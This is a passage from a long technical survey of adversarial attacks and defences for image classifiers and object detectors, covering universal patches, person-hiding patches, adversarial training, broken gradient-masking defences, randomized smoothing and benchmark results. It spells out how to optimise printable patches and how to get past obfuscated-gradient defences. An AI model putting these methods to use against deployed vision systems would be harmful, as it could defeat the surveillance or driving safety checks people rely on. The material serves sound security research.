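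Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers behind the 2017 objection, soon supplied part of the missing evidence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they made physical objects that fooled the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but only with large perturbations. An attack can therefore survive a moving camera if the attacker accepts a visible change. This does not show whether a missed sign changes how a car drives.

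### Reporting and reproduction

The success rates in these experiments can't be ranked, because each group counted different things under different conditions. Wei and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions, so a high success rate means little without the other two. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that papers report how long an attack persists, whether it works on other sensors such as infrared cameras, and how realistic the object carrying the pattern is. By that standard, a success rate over separate photographs is incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or come in one long run that would reveal the attack.

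Reviews have found problems with reproducing even digital attacks, which involve no printer or camera. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests of gradient-based attacks use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies of attacks that change one or a few pixels and calls the field "methodologically uneven". It rates some studies as only partly reproducible, based on their code and implementation details. Repeating a physical attack also requires a record of the printer, paper, camera, lighting and viewing positions, since any of them can change the result.

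## How does a universal adversarial patch work?

A universal adversarial patch works in scenes that its maker has never seen. By contrast, Sharif's group fitted each pair of eyeglass frames to one wearer, and Eykholt's group fitted its stickers to one kind of road sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printed sticker that causes classifiers to classify images as a toaster. Their method averages over many photographs, as methods for making universal perturbations do, and over many views of the patch, as EOT does.

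### The objective and one training step

For a target label ŷ, the patch p solves

maximise E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

X is a set of training photographs, T a distribution of transformations such as rotation and scaling, and L a distribution of positions. The operator A transforms the patch by t and pastes it over photograph x at position l. The attacker therefore looks for the patch that maximizes the average log-probability of "toaster" across photographs, transformations and positions.

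Each training step works like a step of EOT, but with a new batch of photographs. The attacker pastes the current patch into each photograph at a random position, angle and size, then works back through the scaling and rotation to find the slope of the log-probability of "toaster" with respect to each colour value in the patch. The attacker adds a small multiple of its average slope over the batch to each value, keeping the result within the legal range. The photographs and the classifier's weights stay fixed. Suppose one red value in the patch is 0.60, and its slopes in three photographs are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. The average is +0.2, so with a step size of 0.1 the value rises to 0.62, even though this makes the patch slightly less effective in the third photograph. Over many steps, changes that help on only a few backgrounds tend to cancel out.

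The attacker limits the patch's size but not its contrast. A limit such as 8/255 per pixel keeps an ordinary perturbation faint so that the image's correct label stays the same. A high-contrast patch also leaves the correct label unchanged if enough of the photograph is untouched. For example, a photograph of a banana should still be labeled "banana" after a garish sticker is added, as long as the sticker doesn't cover the banana.

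High contrast makes up for a patch's small area. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels controls 7,500 colour values, and if it changes each by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the changes total 3,750. A perturbation of 8/255 on all 150,528 values of a photograph totals about 4,720. Comparing these totals relies on the linear approximation, which is poor for changes as large as a patch makes, but they show that a small patch need not be a weak attack. High contrast also helps when the patch is printed, because the printer's colour errors are small by comparison.

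### The toaster experiment

Brown's group used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model attack, they trained a patch on one classifier and tested it on the same one. In the ensemble attack, they trained one patch on all five and averaged its success rate across them. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary photograph of a toaster to see how much of the effect came from simply adding a toaster to the scene.

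The researchers tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen photographs, placing the patch at a random position in each. With 400 photographs, the margin of error for each success rate is at most about 5 percentage points. *Adversarial patch* (2018), a blog post on the study, concludes from the plot of success against size that white-box patches are already very successful at 10% of the image. If that means 10% of the area, it equals a square about 95 pixels on a side in a 299-by-299 image. The toaster photograph was far less successful than the trained patches.

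Ten percent of the image is still a large area compared with what easier attacks need. Brown and colleagues cite an attack on CIFAR-10 that fools a network on most pictures by changing one pixel in 1,024. But that attack accepts any wrong label and computes a new change for each picture. A reliable black-box patch has to produce a chosen label in any scene, so it must cover much more of the image. The black-box test may also have been fairly easy if the fifth classifier was VGG16 or VGG19, because the other of the two, a close relative, was then among the surrogates.

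For the physical test, the group printed the ensemble patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the group put the printed patch on the table, VGG16 classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, since VGG16 was one of the five models used to train the patch. The group documented the test with photographs and a video but gave no success rate over many views, so the test is weaker physical evidence than the turtle or the road signs.

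*Adversarial Patch* also reports a test of the sticker on Demitasse, a phone application whose model was not used in training. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. The test therefore does not fully support the claim that an attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier. The paper suggests that the patch might have worked better if its colours had been optimised for printing, as Sharif's group did. It also advises readers to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, which is consistent with the training, since the published code, *Code from Adversarial Patch*, rotates the patch by at most 22.5 degrees either way.

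### Is the patch more salient than real objects?

Brown and colleagues attribute the attack's success to how classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct during training, so a network has to learn which object is most salient. On their account, the patch determines the label because it is more salient to the network than any real object. The control is consistent with this, since a real toaster in the picture was rarely enough to produce the label "toaster".

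*LaVAN* (2018) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its patches covered only 2% of the pixels and none of the main object, yet they produced chosen labels with very high success rates. The gradients used to find which pixels would have to change to undo the error were often small at the patch compared with other places in the image. However, a gradient measures the effect of a slight change. The classifier's output can be insensitive to slight changes in a strong pattern even if removing the pattern would restore the correct label, so this result is inconclusive.

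A more basic problem is that a classifier gives each image only one label. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, point out that the attack may just add a "deep net toaster" to the picture, which overrides the other classes. Suppose "banana" scores 12 and "toaster" scores 8. Considering only these two classes, the banana's probability is 98%. If the patch raises "toaster" to 17 and leaves "banana" at 12, the banana's probability falls to 0.7%. Brown's group wrote that the patch makes classifiers ignore the other items in the scene, but a classifier's output can't show whether the patch hid the banana or merely outscored it.

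### Patches against object detectors

An object detector can distinguish the two cases because it reports every object it finds. Brown's group predicted that a detector would label the patch a toaster and still label the other objects as it would without the patch.

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that fits the second half of the prediction. With the toaster patch in the picture, the detector Faster R-CNN still recognised all the other objects. The detector proposes about 20,000 regions before classifying them, far more targets than a patch made for a single label can affect. But Brown's group had trained that patch on classifiers, and the prediction fails when an attacker trains a patch on a detector.

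Researchers usually measure this with mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The table gives mAP without a patch and with one, for patches that different groups trained in different ways.

| What the attacker trained the patch to do | Detector | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be the only object found (DPatch), colours unrestricted | Faster R-CNN | 75.1 | 2.9 |
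| Be the only object found (DPatch), legal colours | YOLOv3 | 55.4 | 39.6 |
| Raise the loss on all real objects, legal colours | YOLOv3 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| Hide one category, false detections on the patch removed | YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |

DPatch trains against a false answer key, in which the patch is the only object in the picture. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the detector's region proposals then gathered on the patch, a square of 40 by 40 pixels in the corner. But Lee and Kolter noticed that the method never clips the patch to legal pixel values, so its results don't correspond to real images. When they repeated the attack with clipping, it was much weaker. (They also moved, turned and resized the patch in that test, so clipping may not explain the whole difference.)

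Lee and Kolter instead raised the detector's loss on the real objects in the image. They suspect that DPatch struggles because its loss depends mostly on the part of the image that contains the patch. That loss can be low when the detector reports the patch, even if it still reports everything else. In their method, every real object contributes to the loss, which is highest when the detector misses them all.

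A patch can lower mAP by causing many false detections on itself, even if the detector still finds the real objects. To rule this out, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, deleted all false detections on the patch and used only pictures in which the patch didn't touch the objects they wanted to hide. They trained one patch per category, covering less than 6% of the picture, and tested it on new pictures. The average precision for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7, but it barely changed for dining tables. In a related test with a separate patch for each picture, a white square or random noise in the same place had no effect.

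A patch in the corner can hide a distant object because a fast detector processes the whole image at once, and each output can depend on pixels far from the object. Saha's group tested this by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's last layers, so that each output depended on a smaller area. The patch then had no effect (mAP was 59.6 with and without it), but the change made the detector much less accurate. The toaster patch probably left other detections alone because nobody had trained it to suppress them.

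### Patches on the object itself

Other attacks put the patch on the object they hide. They bear on salience, though they don't test Brown's prediction about the rest of the image. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a patch, about 40 by 40 centimetres, that a person holds in front of the body. The detector it attacks, YOLOv2, gives each candidate box an objectness score for whether it contains anything, and a score for each class. The group trained patches to lower the objectness score, the "person" score, or their product, and added the printability and smoothness terms from the eyeglass attack to the loss.

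Without a patch, the detector found 100% of the people, because its own detections were used as the correct answers. Pasting a patch of random noise into the photographs reduced this to 87.1%. Patches designed to lower the "person" score reduced it to 77.6%, those designed to lower the objectness score to 26.5%, and those designed to lower the product of the two scores to 39.3%. One patch against the product came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear in place of the person. This resembles the toaster attack, where a new object outscores the old one. The objectness patch was more effective and did not depend on a substitute object, so a patch does not have to be a more salient object to work.

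Thys's group found that their patches transferred poorly from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by training a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They tested it on SSD, a detector not used in training, with images from the COCO dataset. SSD's mAP was 32.1 with their patch, 37.5 with the best of the earlier patches they compared, 52.1 with a plain white patch and 56.9 with a grey one. Any patch placed on an object hides part of it, so the fair measure of the attack is the drop of about 20 points from the white patch.

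### From pasted patches to printed ones

Printed detector patches have given mixed results. Lee and Kolter printed theirs on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, where it suppressed detections of moving objects but had less effect on distant objects and those detected with high confidence. Thys and colleagues reported that a printed patch worked well as long as it was held in the right position. Neither group gave a success rate for the printed version. Zhu and colleagues also support their physical claims with example pictures.

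*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested patches filmed from a drone. The researchers fixed a patch 4 feet square to the roof of a Jeep. The patch had caused many false detections as an image file, but they found no frame of the film in which the printed one worked as intended. Hingun (2023), in *REAP*, tested patches on photographs of more than 14,000 traffic signs, matching each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. The results suggested that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler simulations doesn't predict success under realistic conditions.

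### Disguised patches

A patch doesn't have to look like a strange toaster. Brown and colleagues also trained patches to resemble a picture of the attacker's choice, p_orig, under the condition

‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε.

Disguising a patch can bring back a perturbation budget, but this one limits the patch's distance from the disguise rather than from the scene. "Adversarial Patch" used a related method, which penalised the L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its power to fool the classifier.

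*Suppress with a Patch* (2022) recounts how later groups printed patches on T-shirts and tried to make them look natural. According to *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, attackers first used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic pictures, and by 2025 used diffusion models to make patches that blend in with their surroundings. People can still see such a patch, but they have less reason to suspect it.

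### Does an attacker need to stay invisible?

Brown and colleagues argued that many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, so an attacker may not care whether a patch is visible. Even people who notice it may take it for art. They concluded that defending only against small perturbations is not enough.

Gilmer, who had also worked on the patch study, took the argument further with Adams and other colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each type.

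| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that people can't detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
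| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone through its face recognition |

They accepted that a less noticeable attack is often better, since it may last longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can usually still make a visible one. In their best-known example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. This objection also applies to visible stickers. A patch is worth using only where the cruder method would attract attention or could not produce the error the attacker wants.

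Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker who tried 20 random images would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that the network misclassified, without computing a perturbation. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier.

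Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. In his view it also matters whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models, and FGSM errors are predictable even though they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images. He proposed weighing the two kinds of error by how often attackers are present. If a defence raises the ordinary error rate by a points and lowers the error rate under attack by b points, it pays off when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

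a / (a + b).

With a = 5 and b = 60, that share is about 7.7%. The paper puts the threshold at 7.1% for one real defence against small perturbations.

Training a network to resist small perturbations can also fail to protect it from other attacks. Mądry's group trained an MNIST network to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Gilmer's group reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only background pixels, which left the digits easy to read. Drawing a single random line across the image also worked well, taking a median of six attempts to cause an error.

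The paper asks researchers who claim a security benefit to name a realistic attacker, and those who study small budgets for other reasons to explain why. One good reason is that a small budget makes testing easy, because a tester can assume that a slightly changed picture keeps its label without having a person check. Failing a small-budget test is also more informative than passing one. An attacker who controls the whole image file can always choose a faint perturbation, so a network that fails at 8/255 is unsafe against that attacker, but a network that passes may still fail against a patch.

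## How well can classifiers resist imperceptible perturbations?

No known image classifier fully resists imperceptible perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies about three quarters of the test pictures correctly when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Its robustness comes mainly from adversarial training. Most other defences failed against attacks designed for them. Some defences have a mathematical proof of robustness, but the proofs generally cover smaller changes.

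### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is the training. If the result were close to zero, the loss would be small for every allowed perturbation and no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD:

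1. Take a batch of training images and, with the weights fixed, attack each one with a few steps of PGD. (For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps.)
2. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.
3. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones were fitted to the old weights.

Changing the weights in step 2 also changes which perturbation is worst, so the step might not make progress. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that one can ignore this effect for a very small change of weights, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

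Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because the network loses features that are useful on unaltered pictures but easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.04 brighter in pictures of buses than in other pictures. Ordinary training gives the pixel some weight because it helps to predict the label. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can more than reverse the difference, so adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

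Adversarial training only works if the attack used in training is strong. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 levels learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and had no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large. Some small networks gave every picture the same label after training against PGD, though they were accurate after ordinary training.

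The main practical drawback is the extra computation, because every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Researchers now commonly use ten steps on CIFAR-10, which makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

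### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for a defence that avoids this drawback. Defensive distillation, an early candidate, trained two networks in sequence, dividing each one's scores by a large constant, such as 100, before the softmax. The second network learned from the first one's probabilities and was then used without the division. This made its scores about 100 times larger than usual, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanished and attacks that relied on it stalled.

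The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016 fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones. Distillation had only masked the gradient, and the attack avoided this problem by working on the raw scores. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes this result as establishing the pattern of an arms race between attacks and defences.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. A defence can hide the gradient in several ways:

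- It can include an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues call the result a shattered gradient.
- It can change the image or the network at random on every run, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- It can pass the image through a very long chain of computations, over which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

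An attacker can get around a shattered gradient, such as one caused by rounding. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.125 before classification. Values of 0.67 and 0.68 both become 0.625, so the slope is zero and backpropagation gives the attacker no useful gradient. But rounding changes the image only slightly, so the attacker can run the image through the real defence and then backpropagate as if the rounding step had done nothing. This gives an approximate gradient that is good enough to follow over many steps. If it pushes the value from 0.67 to 0.70, the rounded value jumps from 0.625 to 0.75, so a change of 0.03 in the pixel becomes a change of 0.125 in the classifier's input.

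Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Against defences that use randomness, they used EOT, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, which averages the gradient over many random draws. The table compares each defence's percentage accuracy under attack, as reported by its designers, with its accuracy under the new attacks. Input transformations and random resizing were tested on ImageNet, and the other defences on CIFAR-10.

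| Defence | What it does | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same, after training on attacked images | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from pieces of clean images | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing | Changes the image's size and border at random | 32.8 | 0 |
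| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | 46 | 9 |

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to produce images that a classifier defended by random resizing got wrong on ten random draws out of ten. The defense's designers had considered an attack over many random draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy from 47% to 30%, because the encoding's designers had trained the network against a weak attack.

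Some of the seven cases were less clear-cut. Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture with the closest one an image generator can produce, kept an accuracy of 55% on handwritten digits. Another paper had proposed its method as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which was one of the two methods that did not hide gradients.

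### Why adaptive attacks became the rule

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient instead of removing adversarial examples:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, even though it could replace each one with a different picture.
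- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial images computed on another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

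A stricter requirement is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat that particular defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that running existing attacks with their default settings provides little evidence of robustness, because those attacks were tuned against older defences. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to consider what could defeat it and then try hard to defeat it. The attack must still respect the defence's stated limits. If a defence claims to resist L2 perturbations up to 1.5, a larger perturbation does not refute the claim.

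The guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they test a cipher. A defender may keep a small secret, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random numbers for each image meet this standard, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it and recover the list. Athalye and colleagues point out that slowing an attack, say from one second to ten, does not make the model more robust.

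Testing against the worst case matters even without an attacker, because random tests can miss rare failures that an adversarial search looks for directly. A system that fails once in a billion random trials would pass a test of a million trials more than 99.9% of the time.

Defences have continued to fail in familiar ways. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove a perturbation before classification, much as PixelDefend did. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that its robustness collapses when a tester computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness. Even adversarial training can hide gradients, as Li and colleagues found the same year with some settings of TRADES, a popular version that balances the loss on clean images against the loss on attacked ones.

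### Randomized smoothing

A test with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower the figure. A certificate gives a lower limit that no attack can break. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, provides one for any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of an image, adds random noise η to each, asks f to label them and returns the most common label:

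g(x) = the label c for which Pr(f(x + η) = c) is highest, with η ∼ N(0, σ²I).

The noise added to each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies "bus". An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change.

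To find out how many votes the attacker can take away, consider the arrangement that suits the attacker best. This is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "bus" on the near side and every other label beyond it. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve, and 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. The boundary is therefore 1.28σ from the image. An attack of length ‖δ‖ moves the centre of the cloud that much closer to the boundary, and the share of "bus" votes that remains is at least

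Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where p is the original share and Φ is again the normal distribution function. "Bus" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so no attack can change the label within a radius of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2 would leave "bus" with at least 68% of the votes. (The full theorem also uses the share of the second most common label. It gives a somewhat larger radius when the other 10% of votes are split among several labels.)

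The random defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated made the gradient harder to estimate, whereas the proof for smoothing holds however the attacker finds δ. The certified radius depends on p, which one can only estimate by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, one could say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. A much larger radius would need stronger noise, which makes pictures harder to classify. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, so certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images with a large enough radius.

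A radius of 0.32 is small by the standards of most attacks. An attacker could change one colour value by 82 brightness levels, but spreading the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture allows only about 1.5 levels each, compared with 8 under the common L∞ budget. In a photograph with 150,528 values, it allows about 0.2 levels each, less than an ordinary image file can record.

Other certificates come from verifiers, programs that analyse a network's weights to prove that its label cannot change. A bug in the verifier can invalidate the proof, and Talluri cites a benchmark called SoundnessBench that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

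### Results on RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the results of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with those of ordinary models. The robust figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean | Average robust | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust |
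|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The ImageNet budget is half as large as the CIFAR-10 budget, so the gap between the best figures for the two datasets understates the real difference. The same method, MeanSparse, leads in all four rows. Amini and colleagues, who published it in 2024, apply it to a network after training. The most recent model in RobustBench is also from 2024.

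A robust accuracy of 75.28% may be enough if an attacker has to succeed on one particular image, but not if the attacker can choose among several. An attacker with ten random CIFAR-10 images would have a 94% chance of fooling the best model on at least one.

These figures are also upper limits. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defense it is testing, and Talluri reports that a later attack by Guo and colleagues lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't carry over to all others. In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that the models did worse than random guessing when the tester could choose the most damaging attack.

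### The cost in clean accuracy

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, the gap is 12.2 points, and the best ordinary model reaches 91%. These gaps reflect other differences as well as robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design.

Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the comparisons across all datasets used a similar design because no figure had been published for the same one. All the ImageNet comparisons used the same design, so that figure is more reliable. But Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from papers and model collections, with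 different training methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models under L∞ had also trained on extra data, which may have raised their clean accuracy and hidden part of the loss.

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) in which the trade-off is inherent, as in the single-pixel example. Others argue that better training can reduce it. The RobustBench data partly support both positions. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, so much of the early loss was avoidable. Yet only two of the 184 models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points or less.

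### Would more computing power help?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10 if researchers simply used larger networks and more data. The collection has only 50,000 training pictures, so they produced up to 100 million more with image generators. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

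L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data. Further terms account for the quality of the generated pictures, since poor ones raise the remaining loss.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of training data it had. A network with 79 million weights and more data used about the same amount of computation, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. With a larger computing budget, the group reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, then the best result on CIFAR-10.

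The long-term prediction is much less encouraging. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked pictures, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ training operations to match them. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use for AI. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion. The formula correctly predicted results for two sets of generated pictures not used to fit it, but only at ordinary scales. The estimate also assumes current methods. It is good evidence that scaling them up is impractical, but it only weakly supports the exact level of the plateau.

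Adding ordinary training data seems to help less than enlarging the network. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and a network ten times larger with a rate 13.4 points lower. The models with more data also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Data quality mattered too, as the most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times more data came close to matching it but did not.

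The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, and did not use the models' gradients. The results therefore provide little evidence about imperceptible perturbations. They do show that the benefit of training on attacked images can be narrow. A ResNet-50 trained on images with one set of patterns also resisted patterns of other shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

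### Are the models at fault, or the benchmark?

A robust accuracy of 100% would be impossible if some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. Assuming that people would have been right on every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

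The group counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack seems to have changed which object people saw. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. Gaziv and colleagues likewise found that perturbations computed on robust networks can change what people see. This also means that the benchmark gets worse as models improve, because attacks have to change the visible object more often to fool a robust network than an ordinary one.

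The study is small, and the raters belonged to the team that had proposed the explanation. They also labelled the attacked pictures before the clean ones. Seeing a picture once may have helped them label its clean version, which would make the attack look more harmful to people than it was. Some of their errors may have come from the pictures' low resolution, as they are only 32 pixels wide.

Even if the result is taken at face value, the model is responsible for most of its errors under attack. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still failed on 1,902 valid pictures. It got only 632 pictures wrong without any attack, so the attack must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at least 1,270 pictures that still fitted their labels. Accuracy on the benchmark has a ceiling below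 100%, but current models are well short of it.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their findings suggested secure neural networks were within reach. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an essay mainly about language models, call robustness to small perturbations "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. In response to the view that the problem was only ever a simplified stand-in for real security problems, they argue that a field that cannot solve a precisely defined problem has little hope of solving vaguer ones, such as stopping a language model from producing harmful text.

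Classifiers have become substantially more robust on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28% in 2024, even though the later figure was measured under a stronger attack than the one Mądry and colleagues used. But this progress took seven years, hundreds of millions of generated images and a great deal of computation, on a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images with only ten possible labels.

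## How well can classifiers resist patches?

A classifier trained to resist faint perturbations may have little protection against a patch. Suppose two linear classifiers each give the correct label a lead of 1 point. A narrow one relies on 100 pixel values with a weight of 0.1 each, and a broad one relies on 10,000 values with a weight of 0.001 each. Each classifier's weights add up to 10, so changing every value by 0.03 lowers either lead by at most 0.3, and neither label changes. Training against faint perturbations would therefore treat the two as equally good. But if an attacker can change any 100 values by 0.5, the broad classifier's lead falls by at most 0.05, while the narrow one's can fall by 5, which is enough to change its label.

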